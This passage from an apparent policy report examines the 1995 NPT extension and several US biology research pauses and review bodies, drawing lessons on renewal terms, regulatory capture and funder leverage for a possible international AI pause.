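Supporters of a permanent treaty had enough votes. They needed 90 of the 178 parties, and more than 100 had sponsored a Canadian proposal for indefinite extension. But if dozens of members had voted against making the treaty permanent, some of them might have left or cooperated less with inspections. The parties had also failed to agree on whether a vote would be secret, which mattered to governments under pressure from Washington.

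South Africa, which had built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them, helped to find a compromise. It supported indefinite extension but wanted disarmament principles and stronger reviews alongside it. The conference's president, the Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala, combined these into a package. On 11 May the conference declared that a majority existed for indefinite extension and adopted the decision without a vote. No government had to vote for permanence on the record, and those that disliked it could state their reservations afterwards.

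### What was promised in return

The promises were in separate texts that the conference adopted on the same day. Many non-nuclear states regarded them as given in return for the extension, but the extension decision did not depend on anyone keeping them.

| Promise in 1995 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Finish negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests by 1996 | Negotiators finished on time, but the treaty is not in force |
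| Begin talks at once on ending the production of nuclear material for weapons | States have never begun substantive negotiations |
| Make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear arsenals | There are far fewer warheads than in 1995, but the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals has expired |
| Work towards a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction | No such zone exists |
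| Hold stronger reviews every five years | The last three conferences failed to agree on an outcome |

The test ban was the clearest promise because it had a date. China tested a bomb four days after the extension, and France announced a month later that it would resume testing. Both stopped in 1996 and signed the new treaty, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, which gives each of them a veto. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The nuclear states had promised only to complete the negotiations, so they could keep that promise without bringing a legally binding ban into force.

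Russia, Britain and the United States sponsored the Middle East resolution. It mattered most to Arab governments, which were being asked to renounce nuclear weapons permanently while Israel remained outside the treaty. In 2010 the parties agreed to hold a conference on the zone in 2012, but it did not take place. The parties could not outvote Israel because it had never joined the treaty.

At the 2000 review conference, the nuclear states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, again without a date. The 2010 conference added a long list of further actions. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, judges that members still voice strong support for the treaty but have done little to follow through.

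### The 2026 review conference

The parties met again in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 and failed to agree on a final document. They had also failed in 2015, when the United States blocked a proposal connected with the Middle East zone, and in 2022, when Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) notes that three conferences in a row had never failed before.

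The immediate cause this time was a dispute over Iran. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Arms Control Today, 2026) reports, citing diplomats, that the United States insisted on a sentence criticising Iran, while Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, prepared four versions of the document but did not put the last one forward for adoption.

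By then the text contained little for the non-nuclear states. The first draft had repeated the principle that indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the fourth draft omitted this principle, criticism of states that were modernising or expanding their arsenals, and a call for a successor to New START. It would still have reaffirmed the decisions of 1995, 2000 and 2010. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the failure partly on the five nuclear powers for resisting serious discussion of disarmament.

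Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out that all the treaty's obligations remained in force, and the next review will take place in 2031. The nuclear states can therefore block a review, or let one fail, without endangering the other members' promise not to build bombs.

### What the non-nuclear states gave up

If the parties had chosen rolling periods of 25 years, they could have faced another decision in 2020. With today's 191 members, a majority of 96 could have set the terms of renewal, and there are far more than 96 non-nuclear states. The nuclear powers would have had to explain why the test ban was not in force and the talks on nuclear material had not begun, while they needed the other members' support.

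Threatening to end the treaty would not have been very credible, because it protects non-nuclear states from one another. Suppose such a state values the treaty at 10 and having the 1995 promises fulfilled at another 4. If the promises were broken, the state would lose more by ending the treaty than the promises were worth. Renewing the treaty for five years instead of 25 might reduce its value to the state by only 1, because of the added uncertainty. That would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of getting the promised 4 by more than 25 percentage points. The power to grant short renewals was probably the most useful thing the non-nuclear states gave up.

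States can still withdraw individually, but one that does so invites suspicion, sanctions and perhaps attack. A group that shortened a renewal by majority vote would have broken no rule and singled out no state.

Permanence also benefited them. A known end date would have encouraged governments to prepare for it, for example by building up the skills and material for a bomb. More bargaining power might not have secured the promises, since Israel was not a party and the senators who rejected the test ban answered to American voters. The case for rolling periods is strongest for promises that the nuclear governments could have kept by themselves, such as cutting their own stockpiles or closing factories.

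In an AI pause, countries without leading AI companies might accept lasting limits in return for the leading countries' promise to share the benefits, fund safety research or agree on resumption rules. They would do better to get these things before making the limits permanent, or to renew the pause for short periods as each promise is kept. But a renewal date would help them less than it could have helped the non-nuclear states, because a lapse would favour the United States and China.

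## Biology research pauses ended by new review bodies

Biologists and the agencies that fund them have had an easier task than the nuclear negotiators, who had to reach agreement with rivals they could not compel. Since 1974 they have halted experiments several times before anyone had written the rules for resuming them, and in most cases rules followed and the work restarted. The latest pause, which President Trump ordered in May 2025, was still in force in early December 2026.

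| Pause | Who stopped the work | Who wrote the rules for resuming | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, July 1974 | The researchers | A conference, then a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 7 months, with full guidelines 16 months later |
| Bird flu, January 2012 | The researchers | US government agencies | About a year |
| Influenza, SARS and MERS, October 2014 | The US government | The White House and the health department, on an advisory board's advice | 3 years and 2 months |
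| "Dangerous gain-of-function" research, May 2025 | The US government | The White House, which left the review criteria to a new board | 19 months so far |

### Eleven scientists ask for a pause

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different organisms. In the early 1970s they learned to insert such DNA into bacteria, which then copied it. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut and can pass genes to other species, so recombinant DNA that escaped the laboratory might spread widely.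 The eleven signatories acknowledged that the risks were "potential rather than demonstrated".

The pause was to last until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Berg and colleagues also asked the director of NIH, the main American funder of medical research, to consider creating an advisory committee to oversee experiments on the hazards, develop safety procedures and write guidelines. An international meeting would review progress early the next year.

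Scientists universally observed the request even though nobody could enforce it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Complying required little of them, since the pause covered only certain experiments, few laboratories could yet do them, and the planned meeting was months away. Time's *Doomsday* describes the moratorium as a stopgap.

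### Asilomar matches containment to risk

NIH created the committee in October 1974. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. According to the summary statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), their main concern was whether the pause should end. They decided that most of the work could proceed with safeguards but that a few experiments should wait. The NIH committee first met the day after the conference.

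*Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* describes the two principles the conference adopted: researchers should make containment an essential part of experimental design, and its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The participants therefore only had to rank the experiments roughly by risk and choose strong enough barriers for each group, without settling how dangerous recombinant DNA was.

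NIH turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory with good working habits, to P4, a sealed facility with airlocks and showers like those used for the deadliest diseases. Three other levels, EK1 to EK3, ranked the bacteria by how poorly they survived outside the laboratory. At EK2, no more than one in 100 million could survive with the inserted DNA. Inserting mouse DNA into *E. coli*, for example, required P3 and EK2. Six kinds of experiment remained forbidden, including any deliberate release into the environment.

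An AI agreement could borrow this method by allowing each class of training run only in a data centre with matching security. The system's other safeguard, weakened bacteria that die outside the laboratory, has no AI equivalent, because a stolen model works wherever the thief has enough chips.

### The evidence for relaxing the guidelines

The strict guidelines came before most of the evidence about the hazards. In June 1977, specialists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that inserted DNA was very unlikely to make K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, cause epidemics. Decades in the laboratory had left the strain poor at colonising the gut. In January 1978, participants at a meeting in Ascot, England, judged that viral DNA inside bacteria was generally no more dangerous than the virus itself.

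Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, two NIH scientists, then tested a bad case by putting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. Their results, published in 1979, showed that this infected mice far less effectively than the virus itself did. Critics replied that some forms of the recombinant DNA did infect mice when the researchers injected it. The experiment was delayed because it needed a P4 laboratory, and the results came four years after the pause had ended.

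NIH loosened the guidelines in steps. From 1980 most experiments with K-12 needed only P1 containment, and by 1982 the guidelines prohibited no experiments, though some still needed special review. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* attributes the relaxation to better understanding of the risks, and says NIH also moved decisions to local institutions and cut duplicate reviews. In 1981 committee member David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and fellow member Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines voluntary. After public comment, the committee kept them mandatory for researchers with NIH funding.

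### Scientists who regulated their own field

The people who asked for the pause also led the research. Berg and colleagues cited published experiments by two signatories, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, and unpublished results from three signatories, including David Hogness. Hogness then sat on the NIH committee, whose first members were all scientists, and led the group that drafted its guidelines. Dozens of biologists protested that the committee's July 1975 draft was weaker than the Asilomar recommendations. The committee adopted a stricter version that December.

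Like the Seabed Authority, NIH had a double role, because it funded much of the research it regulated. Members of Congress introduced bills in 1977 that would have given regulation of the research to a separate body, but none became law, partly because scientists lobbied against them.

In 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, enlarged the committee to 25 members and required that at least a fifth of them know about subjects such as law, public attitudes, the environment or occupational health. Local biosafety committees, which the 1976 guidelines had required at each funded institution, also had to include outsiders. Today they need at least two outside members, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

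The largest relaxations of the guidelines came after the new members joined the committee, although one would expect them to have slowed the relaxation if the original committee had begun it mainly to suit its own members. The new members may have found the evidence convincing, or they may have depended on the scientists to explain it, in which case the scientists kept what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

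A dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, gives better evidence because the people who reviewed the research had no careers in the field to protect. In July 1976 the city council, worried about a planned laboratory at Harvard, halted all P3 and P4 experiments in the city for three months, and it later extended the pause. It asked a board of local residents to decide what should happen next. The residents heard scientists on both sides for several months and concluded in January 1977 that the research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions, which was much the same conclusion the scientists had reached.

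Later experience supports the decisions to relax the limits. According to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe by 1982, and no known epidemic has come from the routine gene cloning that NIH released from special controls. This is stronger evidence than a lack of incidents during a pause, because it covers decades of work done without those controls.

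The scientists were right about the hazard, but this doesn't show that their committee would have recognised a serious one. The scientists did have a personal reason to be careful, since a laboratory worker would probably have been the first to fall ill. The committee could also ease the limits without losing its purpose. It began reviewing human gene therapy in 1983, and *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* describes how NIH narrowed that role too as the field matured. The whaling commission also found new work but kept its catch limits at zero.

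### The funding pause of 2014

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, often to learn which natural changes would be dangerous. In 2011 scientists announced that they had made an H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. Flu researchers paused such work in January 2012, at first for 60 days. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that they did not resume until January 2013, and that the US government published new policies for risky research the following month.

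In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for certain virus experiments and asked researchers to pause those already funded. The pause covered experiments likely to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or more easily transmitted in mammals through the air.

The pause affected 21 NIH projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. One reason for exemptions was that researchers needed to adapt the MERS virus to mice to test vaccines and treatments. Officials had written the first definition in a hurry, and it covered nearly twice as many projects as NIH ultimately thought it needed to pause. Without exemptions, that definition would have delayed useful work by three years.

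The White House had said from the start that the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, would make recommendations on ending the pause, and that the National Academies would hold meetings to discuss the issue. NIH also hired a company, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits. Its report, more than 1,000 pages long, compared how much different changes to a virus would increase the danger. The absolute danger was much less certain, because nobody had good data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes.

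In May 2016 the board concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research needed extra review, but it didn't name an acceptable level of risk. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the Department of Health and Human Services turned it into a review framework that December, when NIH lifted the pause. A multidisciplinary group within the department would review the proposals that NIH sent it and suggest ways to reduce the risks, according to The Verge Today (2017). The framework applied to work that could reasonably be expected to create a pathogen likely to be highly virulent and to spread widely and uncontrollably in humans.

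### Three projects in five years

By 2022 the department's group had reviewed only three projects. There may have been few to review, since the framework was meant for a small number of experiments. But NIH, which funded the research, again decided which proposals the group saw. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the phrase "reasonably anticipated" in the framework was too vague to ensure that NIH sent the right proposals.

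In one case from the earlier pause, the main argument for letting experiments continue came from the people who wanted to do them. In 2016 NIH staff questioned whether the pause covered experiments with bat coronaviruses under a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. EcoHealth argued that the pause did not cover them, and NIH agreed, on condition that the work stop if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 NIH said that one altered virus had made mice sicker and that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. The viruses in the experiments were too different from the one behind COVID-19 to have caused the pandemic.

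An AI review body created later could write a sound rule and still have little effect if companies or their national regulators decided which training runs it reviewed. It would need the power to select runs for review itself.

In May 2024, the government replaced the 2017 framework with a policy that required special review for a wider range of studies, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Institutions had a year to prepare. The policy was to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, but on 5 May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

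### A deadline that passed during the 2025 pause

The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) required agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until a new policy was complete. The White House's science office had 120 days, until 2 September 2025, to write it. The order set no consequence for missing the deadline, so the suspension continued. The policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

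NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* (June 2025) that it was terminating or suspending projects. Staff at its infectious disease institute had identified projects that might fall under the order, then removed those they judged not to be dangerous. According to an NIH statement reprinted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the agency's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, called for the full list instead. Officials thus suspended the doubtful projects and left the final judgment to a policy that did not yet exist.

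The suspensions covered 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The campaign organisation Treatment Action Group counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards, many for basic research towards new drugs and vaccines, and says that Memoli flagged another 172 awards on all subjects for possible suspension. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so some scientists doubted that the order should cover these projects. In July 2025 ASM (2025), a society of microbiologists, protested to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions were holding back treatments and diagnostic tests.

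The eventual policy did not end the pause either. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the suspension in place until agencies have issued guidance and a single review board exists. Agencies had 90 days, until 18 October, to create the board and 120 days, until 17 November, to send guidance to research institutions. Another passage gives agencies 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue implementation guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms that NIH projects stay paused until both steps are complete. By early December the first two deadlines had passed, apparently with no announcement of the board or the guidance.

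The White House could move the end of the pause in this way because the 2025 order used the words "at least until". Scientists had to wait for a policy, and then for a board that still had to write its criteria for judging proposals. The parties to an AI pause could face the same delay if the body they created later met its deadline by publishing rules that depended on another institution.

### What will resume and what will not

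When the suspension ends, some of the research will still be ineligible for federal money. The policy prohibits funding for experiments that aim for, achieve or have a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, if they could also cause serious harm to society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. If an experiment only might produce such an outcome, the board will review it and the funding agency will decide.

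One of these two groups faces a ban and the other a review. To tell them apart, officials must distinguish a "substantial risk" of a forbidden outcome from a "non-trivial likelihood" of one, and neither phrase is defined numerically. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an official of the microbiologists' society said the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research.

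The board is better protected against capture by researchers than the 1974 committee was. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, and they will include specialists in law enforcement, national security and ethics as well as biology. The board can also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers say raise no concern, so it won't depend entirely on the agencies to send it cases. But it may be less independent of the government, because the White House has the final say over how agencies carry out the policy and some of the board's members will be officials.

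### What one funder can do

NIH can make researchers comply because they need its money. Its recombinant-DNA guidelines are a condition of its grants and apply to institutions it supports, as NIH (2026) notes in comparing them with the replacement it proposed that August. The July policy has harsher penalties. A researcher or university that violates it can lose current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. Institutions must also report potentially dangerous work they fund from other sources.

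A funder can therefore start a pause without a treaty, change the rules without a vote of the people they bind, and grant exemptions case by case. No laboratory can block a decision by refusing to ratify it. A university that refused to comply would lose money, while its competitors carried on and applied for the same grants. When two rival states disagree about an AI pause, neither controls the other's funding, and the one that refuses to pause may gain an advantage.

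This power extends only to research that the government funds. In the July policy, the U.S. Government acknowledges that it needs legislation to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States. The 2025 order gave officials until November 2025 to develop a strategy for research without federal funding and propose any laws it required, but the new policy leaves further measures to a working group. The policy also bars federally funded researchers from covered work with certain foreign entities (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). The ban keeps American money out of such projects, but a foreign government can still fund the work, and NIH can no longer attach safety conditions to a grant it has cancelled.

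In the 1970s other countries followed the American guidelines or wrote similar ones without any such pressure. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, European governments could choose between the NIH guidelines and a British set. A European liaison committee created in 1977 included NIH. Scientists in these countries wanted to work together and publish their results, and a country gained little military or economic advantage by allowing riskier experiments than its neighbours.

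States behaved differently when they saw such an advantage. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) contrasts Asilomar, which individual scientists organised, with the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between states that took effect a month later. The convention bans biological weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union helped write it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme for more than a decade. Soviet scientists worked for a government that wanted the weapons and paid for them.

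Frontier AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers, so no public agency could pause their work by withholding grants. A government could gain similar power over companies on its territory by requiring a licence for large training runs or controlling the supply of chips. The United States and China could each use such powers to enforce a pause at home, but they would still have to agree on when to lift it.
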